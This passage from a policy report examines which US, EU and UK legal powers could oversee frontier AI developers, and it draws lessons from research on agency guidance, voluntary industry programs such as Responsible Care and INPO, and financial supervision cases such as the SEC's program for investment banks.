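Most of the statutes that agencies would rely on predate modern AI, so ambitious regulation would require reading them broadly, and judges now review such readings without deferring to the agency. The FTC and the FDA have both lost cases after stretching older laws. In a summary from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024), one scholar objected that the Supreme Court was taking over policy decisions as well as legal ones. Another, Andy Mergen, warned of "instability" for industries that depend on clear signals from regulators. An AI developer planning tests for next year's model would have to guess whether an agency's testing requirement would survive in court.

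The opposite reading is that *Chevron* already had little effect. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under it since 2016. *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) adds that the doctrine mattered only in the fairly narrow class of cases where a court disagreed with an agency's reading of a statute but still found it reasonable. It never governed policy choices that Congress had expressly delegated to agencies. None of the cases stops an agency from publishing advice that it does not present as binding.

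The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 shows how much a government can set up without new legal powers. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR Group, 2026) reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

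Even so, two law firms expect the arrangement to have some force. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form" but stresses the significant institutional machinery behind it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that participation may become an industry norm.

An agency doesn't need a court to defer to it when it only gives advice, but to compel a reluctant developer it needs a statute that clearly authorizes it to do so. The Supreme Court now examines that authority more closely. The case law therefore pushes agencies toward voluntary measures, which developers can legally refuse.

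### Guidance in the EU and Britain

European Commission guidelines do not bind companies either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can rule definitively on what the AI Act means. But once the Commission has published its approach, it cannot depart from that approach in a particular case without reasons that are compatible with equal treatment. A developer that relies on the July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models therefore has some protection against the Commission, but not against a judge who reads the Act differently.

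British courts also decide for themselves what statutes mean, and they generally hold a public body to its published policy unless the body has a good reason to depart from it. Parliament can give guidance extra weight. For example, the Data Protection Act 2018 requires courts to take the privacy regulator's statutory codes into account where relevant. In its 2023 white paper on AI, the government asked existing regulators to apply shared principles, at first without a statutory duty to do so.

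### Four existing powers

The **Federal Trade Commission** (FTC) polices "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" across most of the economy. A company acts deceptively if its claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury.

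The ban on deception can give a voluntary commitment some legal force. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If a signatory told customers that auditors had checked its safeguards when they had not, the FTC could sue over the false claim. The FTC could not make another company sign or stop a signatory from openly withdrawing. A company can also reduce its risk of making a deceptive claim by promising less.

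The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no promise about it, so the agency could argue that releasing a model with weak safeguards is unfair. The argument works better for fraud or leaked personal data than for a stolen model or a weapon, because victims of the latter two may have had no dealings with the developer.

The FTC can demand documents and sworn reports, and it can order a company to change its practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, only for violating an earlier order or a specific regulation. Genuine nonprofits mostly fall outside its authority, so it may be unable to act if a charity publishes a powerful model. The agency's guidance can also work against regulation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the FTC to issue a policy statement on when federal law displaces state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.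 The statement cannot displace a state law unless a court agrees with its reasoning.

The **Defense Production Act** (DPA) of 1950 allows the President to make companies accept federal contracts and give them priority. A government could use it to get scarce computing power ahead of other customers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise get it without significantly disrupting the civilian market. Because these are powers to obtain goods, they would be an odd basis for keeping an unsafe model off the market.

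The DPA's power to gather information is more useful for safety. The President can require reports, inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether US industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department conducts such studies regularly. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried the announcement of a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to additive manufacturing. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, but the risk of prison might concern its executives.

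Most of the DPA also expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals, but Congress let the law lapse in 1990–91 and again in October and November 2025. During the second lapse, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, by the law firm Haynes Boone. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, and the reporting power is not one of them.

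Congress extended the DPA again in a stopgap law, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The President signed that law in September 2026, and it funds agencies only until December 11. A House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the DPA until 2031 but limit the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters.

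**Export controls.** Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department can require a license to export listed goods, software or technology, or to share controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. This authority covers advanced chips and can cover model weights. In January 2025, Commerce issued a regulation requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, the new administration announced that it would rescind the regulation and not enforce it.

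Congress exempted export controls from notice and comment and from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Commerce can act unusually fast. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. But the controls apply only when technology goes abroad or to a foreign national. They don't govern how a developer tests a model before releasing it to Americans, and they generally exclude published technology, including weights that anyone can download.

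A government can require testing, security measures or incident reporting in its procurement contracts. A contractor that knowingly lies about compliance to get paid risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. Many developers want this business. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

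Contract terms can also influence how models behave. A July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles on truthfulness and neutrality. The next president could replace those principles. A developer can also turn down the contract. An administration that tries to regulate a contractor's whole business through contract terms may lose in court. Several courts blocked the 2021 vaccination mandate for contractors' staff because it went beyond the President's power over purchasing.

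### The reporting duty for large training runs

The US government has tried once to use an existing statute to put a standing duty on frontier developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. An executive order can instruct agencies but cannot give them new powers over private companies, so Biden's order relied on the power to gather information under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

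Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified on January 26, 2024, less than three months after the order. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, covered the new requirement three days later. Turning a single survey into a permanent duty took longer. Commerce published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, and it would have worked as follows:

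- A company came under the duty if it planned, within six months, a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. So did anyone acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with links between machines faster than 300 gigabits a second.
- Each quarter, the company had to notify Commerce of its plans.
- Commerce would then send questions about security, who held the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming. The company had 30 days to answer.
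- Commerce could send back an incomplete answer, which the company had to correct within 14 days, and ask follow-up questions with a deadline of seven days.
- A company with nothing more to report had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It justified the duty on military grounds, arguing that makers of weapons and cybersecurity tools were starting to use these models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable, whether attackers could tamper with them, and what enemies might do with them.

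The legal basis was better than for most new uses of old statutes. Congress had expressly authorized the President to demand reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and under *Loper Bright* courts must respect such delegations. A reporting duty for at most 15 rich companies would also be hard to present as a major question. A developer could still have argued that Congress wanted studies of industrial capacity and had never approved a permanent system of safety reporting. No court decided the point, because Commerce never finished the regulation. The proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, was still a draft when the policy tracker AGORA collected a copy in November 2024.

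Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes was the administration's first day in office. The order had lasted less than 15 months. The statutory power behind it remained, so a later president could demand the same reports without asking Congress, as long as the Defense Production Act was in force at the time.

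Finishing the regulation would have made the duty harder to undo, because an agency normally needs notice and comment to repeal a regulation as well as to issue one. But the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress quickly cancel recent regulations with the President's signature, and this one would have been recent enough. Even if the regulation had lasted, a company could have reported an alarming test result on time and released the model the next day, because the reporting rule would have given Commerce no power to stop the release.

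### Five questions for finding a statutory gap

These cases and powers suggest five questions to ask about any duty a government wants to impose. No court uses these questions as a test.

1. Does any law reach this actor?
2. Does that law impose the duty, or clearly authorize an agency to impose it?
3. Can the government obtain the information it needs to check compliance?
4. Is there a remedy that bites, meaning one costly enough to change what a company does?
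5. Will the arrangement survive a change of government or a court challenge?

The answers differ sharply between duties. The table applies the questions to three duties under US federal law, leaving aside what states have enacted.

| Question | Not lying to customers about safety tests | Reporting large training runs | Holding back a model that fails a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Yes for companies, mostly no for nonprofits | Yes, through the DPA | Partly: the FTC reaches companies, and export controls reach foreign releases |
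| Duty | Yes | Only if a president chooses to impose it | No general duty |
| Information | Yes, through FTC investigations | Yes | Partly, through DPA reports |
| Remedy | Orders first, with fines mainly for later violations | A small fine, or prison for willful refusal | No general power to block a domestic release in advance |
| Survival | The law lasts, but enforcement priorities change | No: one president revoked the duty, and the DPA itself can lapse | An agency that claimed this power under an old statute would probably lose in court |

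Agencies can bar companies from lying about safety tests without a new statute, although larger penalties for a first offense would help. They can also require companies to report, but that duty is fragile. Congress could fix that with a short law that makes the reports permanent and raises the fine. No existing law requires companies to hold back an unsafe model. An agency can publish guidance on when to do so, and careful companies may follow it, but only a legislature can give the agency power to stop companies that don't.

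## Interview and statistical studies of compliance without compulsion

Companies often follow agency guidance that no court would enforce. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, studied why for ACUS, the advisory body on agency procedure. His *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) draws on interviews with 135 people in eight areas of regulation, including drugs, banking, pollution and workplace safety. About half worked in industry and a quarter in government, and most of the others came from advocacy groups and unions. Of the 100 interviewees outside the agencies, 58 were former officials.

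Parrillo found his interviewees by asking each one who else knew the subject. This is a good way to learn how guidance works in practice, but the sample isn't random, so the interviews can't show what share of companies comply.

### Why companies follow guidance

The strongest pressure comes from *pre-approval*, where a company needs an agency's consent before it can sell a product or receive a benefit. Drug makers spend up to hundreds of millions of dollars on studies before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether they can sell a drug. If the agency has published advice on how to design those studies, a company that ignores it risks wasting that money. The general counsel of GlaxoSmithKline told Parrillo that when the FDA says "jump" on these approvals, you ask "how high?"

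An agency has more leverage if it can also delay its decision. Carmakers cannot ship a new model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies its emissions, and a year's delay may let a competitor get ahead. A paper mill that applies on time to renew its air permit can keep operating under the old one, so it can argue with the agency without having to shut down. An agency can also lose leverage after approval. An EPA official said that pesticide makers do what the agency wants before it registers a product, but can answer later requests with "thanks, we're not interested."

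Banks follow guidance because they deal with their regulators all the time. One agency or another typically examines a bank about once a year, and the largest banks have examiners on site year-round. Banking law is so complicated that every bank breaks some part of it, and a bank wants its examiners to treat those breaches as honest mistakes. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something was only guidance. Another interviewee thought a bank would give up a $10 million or $20 million line of business to avoid antagonizing its regulator, but might resist if $100 million was at stake.

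Whether a company follows guidance also depends on who handles it inside the company. Many banks and healthcare companies have large compliance departments, and drug companies have regulatory affairs staff who manage relations with the FDA. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer, said these staff see disagreement with the agency as failure and treat guidance as "the law". A company's lawyers might be more willing to argue, but they often don't make the decision.

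Finally, a company may fear an enforcement case. That fear depends on the chance of getting caught, the cost of defending itself even if it wins, the chance of losing and the size of the penalty. The government can exclude a hospital from Medicare, the federal health program for older people, and several hospitals closed soon after being excluded, so few hospitals would risk exclusion to test a legal theory about guidance.

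Only four interviewees said that companies follow guidance because courts defer to agencies. The interviews took place in 2016 and 2017, before the Supreme Court cut back that deference in *Kisor* and *Loper Bright*. If deference matters as little to companies as the interviews suggest, those rulings may have weakened guidance less in daily practice than in court.

Parrillo stresses that officials rarely create these pressures themselves. The pressures come mostly from statutes that require approvals, authorize inspections or set penalties. Guidance can therefore have great practical force without being binding, but it gets much of that force from hard law.

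### Where guidance has little effect

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, lacks most of these sources of pressure. It approves nothing in advance and has so few inspectors that it could visit the average employer only about once a century. Its fines were often $3,000 to $5,000. John Newquist, who had worked at OSHA for 29 years, said the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Large companies paid more attention. Mines were also different, because a separate agency inspected each one four times a year and routinely gave it guidance.

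The FTC has similar trouble. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, said the agency sued about 25 companies that cheated people trying to settle their debts, but it had to prove each case from the beginning, and many other scams continued. It made real progress only after it issued a regulation defining the illegal conduct. Vladeck thought guidance could hold companies to norms that their industry already accepted, but could not establish more ambitious ones.

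That is a bad sign for frontier AI in the United States, where the FTC is one of the few agencies that can already act against developers. The other pressures are also weak or incomplete.

| Pressure | Where it is strong | US frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval | New drugs and pesticides | No federal approval for domestic release; some leverage through government contracts and export licenses |
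| Continuous supervision | Banks | Voluntary government testing, but no compulsory program of regular examinations |
| Compliance staff | Drug companies, banks and hospitals | Enough money to hire them, but no single safety regulator for them to answer to |
| Fear of enforcement | Medicare providers | FTC investigations and orders, with fines mainly for later violations |

Developers that want government contracts have a reason to stay on good terms with officials, which could lead them to follow advice on other matters too. Similarly, one interviewee said that makers of antibiotics followed FDA guidance on claims about promoting growth in animals, partly because they needed the agency's approval for other products. The voluntary testing that President Trump ordered in June 2026 may also create the kind of regular contact that banks have with their examiners, but developers, unlike banks,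 can opt out.

Developers could also be less inclined to follow guidance because they know more than the agency issuing it. Some of Parrillo's interviewees said large companies' safety departments were often ahead of OSHA and more willing to question its guidance. A frontier developer's safety researchers may likewise treat an agency's advice as one opinion among several, and sometimes they will be right.

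Bad publicity probably helps less than it seems. According to share-price research that Parrillo reviews, investors punish a company heavily for cheating its customers or shareholders. In accounting fraud cases, the loss in share value was about seven times the penalties and settlements. When the harm falls on outsiders, as pollution usually does, the share price drops by about as much as the company will eventually pay. By that logic, a developer has more to fear from misleading its subscribers than from a cyberattack on people who never used its product.

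### How long regulations take

Agencies keep using guidance despite these weaknesses because regulations take so long. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that OSHA standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years to develop, with an average of more than seven years. Experts and officials attributed the delays to additional procedures, shifting priorities and strict judicial review. A 2009 GAO study of 16 regulations from several agencies found an average of about four years, so OSHA is slower than most. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons would double more than 20 times during the average OSHA rulemaking.

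The delays can lead to deaths. According to testimony before the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labor policy, federal accident investigators had recommended an OSHA regulation on explosive dust. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. OSHA was still working on the problem nearly six years after the recommendation.

Congress can speed up rulemaking by setting deadlines. Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* reports that nine of the 58 standards GAO examined had statutory deadlines, and that OSHA finished these in half the time on average. Congress may have set deadlines for more urgent or less contested subjects, so a deadline might not halve the time for every regulation.

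Guidance is harder to time because nobody keeps a complete record of it, but one dispute allows a comparison with regulation. In June 2006, a divided Supreme Court left unclear which waters federal law protects. The EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers issued guidance within a year but did not finish a new regulation until 2015, and a court then blocked it. However, the guidance left it unclear whether the law covered many properties. The EPA's director of water enforcement wrote in 2008 that the agency lacked the resources to investigate them individually, which gave owners more reason to ignore the law.

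OSHA has one of the strongest reasons to use guidance as a shortcut, because its regulations take so long to issue, yet many companies ignore its guidance. An agency that is slow to issue regulations therefore can't assume that guidance will achieve the same result.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Interviews can explain why a company follows advice, but they can't show whether the public is safer as a result. To find that out, researchers need to measure outcomes and compare companies that joined a program with similar ones that didn't. The US chemical industry's Responsible Care program allows such a comparison.

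The industry's trade association adopted the program in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the program, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

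In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They used emissions reports that federal law required the facilities to file, and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. Because large facilities and some types of production pollute more, they scored each facility against others of its size and type.

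The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies that stayed out. Because members choose to join, they may differ from nonmembers before the program has any effect, a problem called *self-selection*. A program will look better than it is if it attracts careful companies, and may look worse if it attracts companies with problems. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers had more to gain from joining because they could learn from better companies, but could also use membership to reassure critics or defend themselves after an accident.

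Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than nonmembers. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that removed lasting differences between companies. Members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the study, so there was little data for this test. The results give no sign that membership helped, but they are weaker evidence that it did harm.

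The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The association could have published its members' reductions as evidence of the program's great success, even though nonmembers were improving faster.

Nonmembers are an imperfect comparison group, however. They began to improve faster after Responsible Care started, and King and Lenox suggest that the program may have directed public attention toward nonmembers. If so, the program helped reduce their pollution, which would make it look less effective in a simple comparison of members with nonmembers.

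Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection more directly. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used *instrumental variables*, factors that influence whether a company joins but should not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. For example, the features of a company's other plants may make membership more attractive. They used the differences in membership that came from such factors to estimate the effect of the program itself.

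They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. This is stronger evidence of harm than King and Lenox had, but it assumes that conditions at a company's other plants don't affect pollution at the plant being studied. That assumption may not hold if the same managers set environmental policy across the company.

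Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also studied serious accidents, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, and this time the results favored Responsible Care. The difference may depend on who is harmed. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. In AI, voluntary codes might similarly do more to prevent the theft of a valuable model than to prevent harm to outsiders.

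From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to obtain certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The early findings therefore describe a program without outside checks, and a voluntary program with such checks might do better.

### Evidence from other voluntary programs

Results elsewhere are mixed, and several are discouraging. According to EPOnline's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008), Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides examined more than 30,000 firms and found that those in voluntary environmental programs did worse than those outside them. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate in which some researchers find these programs quite effective and others find them useless or counterproductive.

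Researchers disagree about whether the EPA's 33/50 program worked. The program, which began in 1991, asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Parrillo cites a study by Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam, who found that participants cut pollution and then faced less enforcement. Vidovic and colleagues list Gamper-Rabindran's study of the program, from two years earlier, among those that found no benefit.

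*Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck, 2009) reviews this research, covering both why organizations join and what the programs achieve. Strict requirements may change each member's behavior but discourage companies from joining, while easy ones may attract many members but change very little. The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of a program's effect.

The EPA's Performance Track program rewarded companies with good environmental records, but the agency did not track emissions from companies outside the program. As a result, Coglianese writes in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, the EPA could never show that the program produced improvements that members would not have made anyway.

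The EPA's attempt to learn about nanomaterials failed at an earlier stage. In January 2008, the agency asked companies to volunteer information about the very small engineered particles they were making or using. By the end of the year, 29 companies or trade associations had responded, and only four had agreed to the more demanding task of developing new safety data. The EPA estimated that it had received no reports on about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. It took the agency until 2017 to issue a mandatory reporting regulation, though it didn't need a new statute because Congress had given it the power decades earlier.

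Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* points out that governments mostly use these programs for pollutants they have not yet regulated, often because the legal authority would be hard to get. An ideal law is therefore not always the right comparison, and a program with a small benefit may still be better than nothing. But it could do harm if legislators treat it as a solution and stop working on a law.

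### Nuclear power and the threat of enforcement

The nuclear industry is a much more encouraging example. In 1979, months after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects its members' plants, grades them and shares the grades with their chief executives. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of the institute in 1994, judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

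King and Lenox compare INPO with Responsible Care and give several reasons for INPO's success. The nuclear power industry had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility lost less by spending money on safety. INPO was also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave its assessments of plants to the commission, which carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

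The evidence for INPO is weaker in one respect than the evidence on Responsible Care, because every US utility with a nuclear plant belonged to INPO, which left no similar nonmembers for comparison. The government also tightened regulation after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) tested the role of government pressure with data on many more companies. The researchers studied industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under an EPA policy that offered lower penalties to companies that found and disclosed their own violations.

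Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep promises made under an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

They did find benefits under the right conditions. In a later study that Parrillo cites, companies with internal audit systems had better environmental performance than similar companies without them. Companies that disclosed their violations also received fewer inspections afterwards, which gave them a practical reason to cooperate.

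In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King similarly wrote that effective programs need impartial checks on compliance and pressure from advocacy groups or the threat of government regulation. This fits with Short and Toffel's results if the pressure is a steady background condition. If the government instead forces a particular company to make a promise, that promise may be insincere.

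### From chemical plants to a few AI developers

The numbers from these studies don't apply directly to AI. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's 16% is an average across thousands of plants emitting chemicals that people know how to measure. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and the most serious risks involve rare events that may not have happened yet.

Finding a comparison group is also harder. If almost every leading developer signs a commitment, researchers have no similar group of nonsigners. They can score how well each company keeps its promises, but a high score doesn't show that the promise caused the behavior. Comparing a developer with its own past doesn't solve this either, because its models, competitors and legal duties may also have changed.

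In some ways frontier AI looks more like the nuclear power industry than the chemical industry. There are few companies, they can watch one another closely, and a disaster at one would damage the rest. But nuclear utilities had limited competition and a regulator that could close a plant. AI developers compete intensely and face no such regulator in the United States, so an AI version of INPO would lack two of the conditions that King and Lenox think made the original work.

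Still, some findings hold across these differences. Joining a voluntary program is poor evidence that a company is safe, since companies with the most to hide may benefit most from joining. Companies with bad records are also the least likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation works least well on the companies that most need regulating.

Parrillo's interviews, Short and Toffel's statistics and the history of INPO all suggest that voluntary norms work better when an agency can inspect companies or punish them. Because these sources have different weaknesses, together they make a stronger case for legal pressure than any one of them does alone. None of them shows that a government must write every safety practice into law. A statute that created a capable regulator could make the regulator's guidance, and perhaps the industry's own codes, much more effective.

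Researchers could test Responsible Care only because a separate law made factories report their emissions, whether or not they belonged to the program. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A duty to report serious incidents and test results would serve a similar purpose for frontier AI, much as breach-notification laws make companies disclose data leaks. Without that duty, the public would have to judge voluntary commitments largely on what the companies choose to disclose.

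## Case histories from financial regulation

Banks follow guidance more closely than most companies do, and Parrillo's interviewees attribute this largely to examiners who are always nearby and have statutory powers. But financial regulators have also tried supervision that companies could leave at will, guidance that covered only part of a market, and binding principles that officials did not apply very firmly. The results help show which of the five questions about a statutory gap (reach, duty, information, remedy and survival) matter most.

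### The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks

In the early 2000s, no US agency supervised the five largest independent investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley) as whole companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities, but had no authority over the holding companies that owned them. The Federal Reserve supervised the parent companies of ordinary banks, but not these five firms. Congress had rewritten the law on financial groups in 1999 without closing this gap.

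In 2004, the SEC began allowing broker-dealers in these groups to leave the standard capital rule and use mathematical models to calculate how much *capital* (owners' money that absorbs losses) they needed. In return, a broker-dealer's holding company had to let the SEC supervise the whole group. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the firms agreed partly because the new method treated them more favorably and partly because of an EU directive, under which groups without equivalent supervision at home faced significant restrictions on their European business. The program was voluntary, but the firms' main reasons for joining came from binding laws.

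Members had to report regularly, let inspectors examine their books and keep enough liquid assets to survive a year without unsecured loans. They also had to calculate a capital ratio under the international Basel standards. After four years, the SEC and its inspector general still disagreed about whether the program had a capital requirement. The inspector general treated 10% as the required minimum, the level at which the Federal Reserve considered a bank's parent company well capitalized. SEC staff replied that firms only had to report the ratio.

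Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, met these standards until it collapsed. In early March 2008, it had $21 billion in liquid assets against a requirement of $5 billion, and its capital ratio was above 10%. Then rumors spread, lenders refused it credit even against high-quality collateral, and within a week it faced bankruptcy. JPMorgan Chase bought it with financial support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

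The SEC's liquidity test had assumed that a firm in trouble could still borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns had stopped relying on that assumption more than a year earlier, when it began planning for a 60-day crisis and trying to arrange guaranteed loans in advance. It judged the danger more realistically than its regulator did, but it still failed.

SEC staff had noticed other warning signs. Bear Stearns held so many mortgage securities that it sometimes exceeded its internal limits. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, was about 33 to 1, and the program set no limit on it. The staff knew that the firm's risk managers were understaffed and sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities. They discussed many of these problems but did not make the firm reduce its risks. The SEC Office of Inspector General concluded that the staff acted as if they had no mandate to demand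 more capital while the firm's capital ratio stayed above 10%. The program employed about 25 people and assigned three to monitor each firm.

SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the program on September 26, 2008. In his *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that firms' freedom to withdraw had weakened the program's authority. By then the program had no independent investment banks left to supervise. Lehman had gone bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

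Cox's explanation is incomplete, because the SEC was also failing to enforce a mandatory rule. In a companion audit, the SEC Office of Inspector General found that nearly a third of the broker-dealers required to file certain risk reports had not filed them. Staff reviewed the filings of only six of 146 firms in depth. A statute would have let the SEC demand more capital from Bear Stearns and stopped the firm from leaving, but officials would still have had to use that power.

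The SEC's staff rejected the audit as "fundamentally flawed". They complained that its outside expert had spent only three hours with them and that the auditors had not interviewed the division's senior managers. They also pointed out that they had applied the international capital standards conservatively and added a liquidity requirement. The inspector general had not tried to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, so the audit can't show that better supervision would have saved the firm, but it is stronger evidence of what the staff knew and failed to act on.

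No statute gave any agency authority over the holding companies. In July 2008, Cox asked Congress for power to set capital and liquidity standards, inspect these groups, restrict a weakening firm's operations and make it sell businesses. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 instead created a council of regulators that can place a financial company under Federal Reserve supervision, without the company's consent, if its failure could threaten US financial stability. The Federal Reserve must then impose stricter standards. The Act also stopped large bank holding companies that had taken rescue money from escaping this supervision by giving up their banks.

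The Dodd-Frank Act gave regulators lasting authority over large financial companies that are not banks, but its effect depended on officials' willingness to use it. The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife for stricter supervision. A court overturned MetLife's designation in 2016, and the council had released the other three companies by October 2018, which left none of the four designated.

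### The guidance on leveraged lending

A *leveraged loan* is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt, often to pay for a buyout. After the financial crisis, US regulators worried that banks were making these loans too freely. In March 2013, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*.

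The guidance was not binding, but it gave specific thresholds for a borrower's debt relative to its annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. According to Mondaq's *US Federal Bank Regulators Issue Final Leveraged Lending Guidance*, debt of more than six times those earnings would "raise concerns for most industries". Each bank wrote its own definition of a leveraged loan, but the agencies expected that definition to cover most borrowers with total debt above four times earnings.

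Banks did cut back on these loans, though not immediately. *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies clarified it in a list of answers to common questions in November 2014, about 20 months after it was issued. A general fall in demand would not easily explain why the most closely supervised banks cut back the most. The pattern fits Parrillo's account of continuous supervision and suggests that banks were responding to what they expected their examiners to do as much as to the text of the guidance.

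But Kim and colleagues found that much of the lending moved to nonbanks, such as investment funds, which the guidance did not cover. The nonbanks lent no more carelessly than banks, but they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance the loans that banks were no longer making. Some of the risk may therefore have returned to the banks indirectly. The guidance changed what the largest banks did, but it is much less clear that it made the financial system safer.

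Senator Pat Toomey asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine the leveraged lending guidance. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) concluded that the guidance was both a policy statement and a "rule" under that law, so the agencies should have sent it to Congress. They had treated it as too informal to submit while examiners were using it to influence billions of dollars of lending.

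On December 5, 2025, the OCC and the FDIC withdrew the interagency leveraged lending guidance, effective the same day. Sullivan & Cromwell's *OCC and FDIC Rescind Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2025) reports that the two agencies called it "overly restrictive" and cited the failure to submit it to Congress properly. The Federal Reserve did not join them. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) notes that it was unclear whether the Federal Reserve's version had any legal effect.

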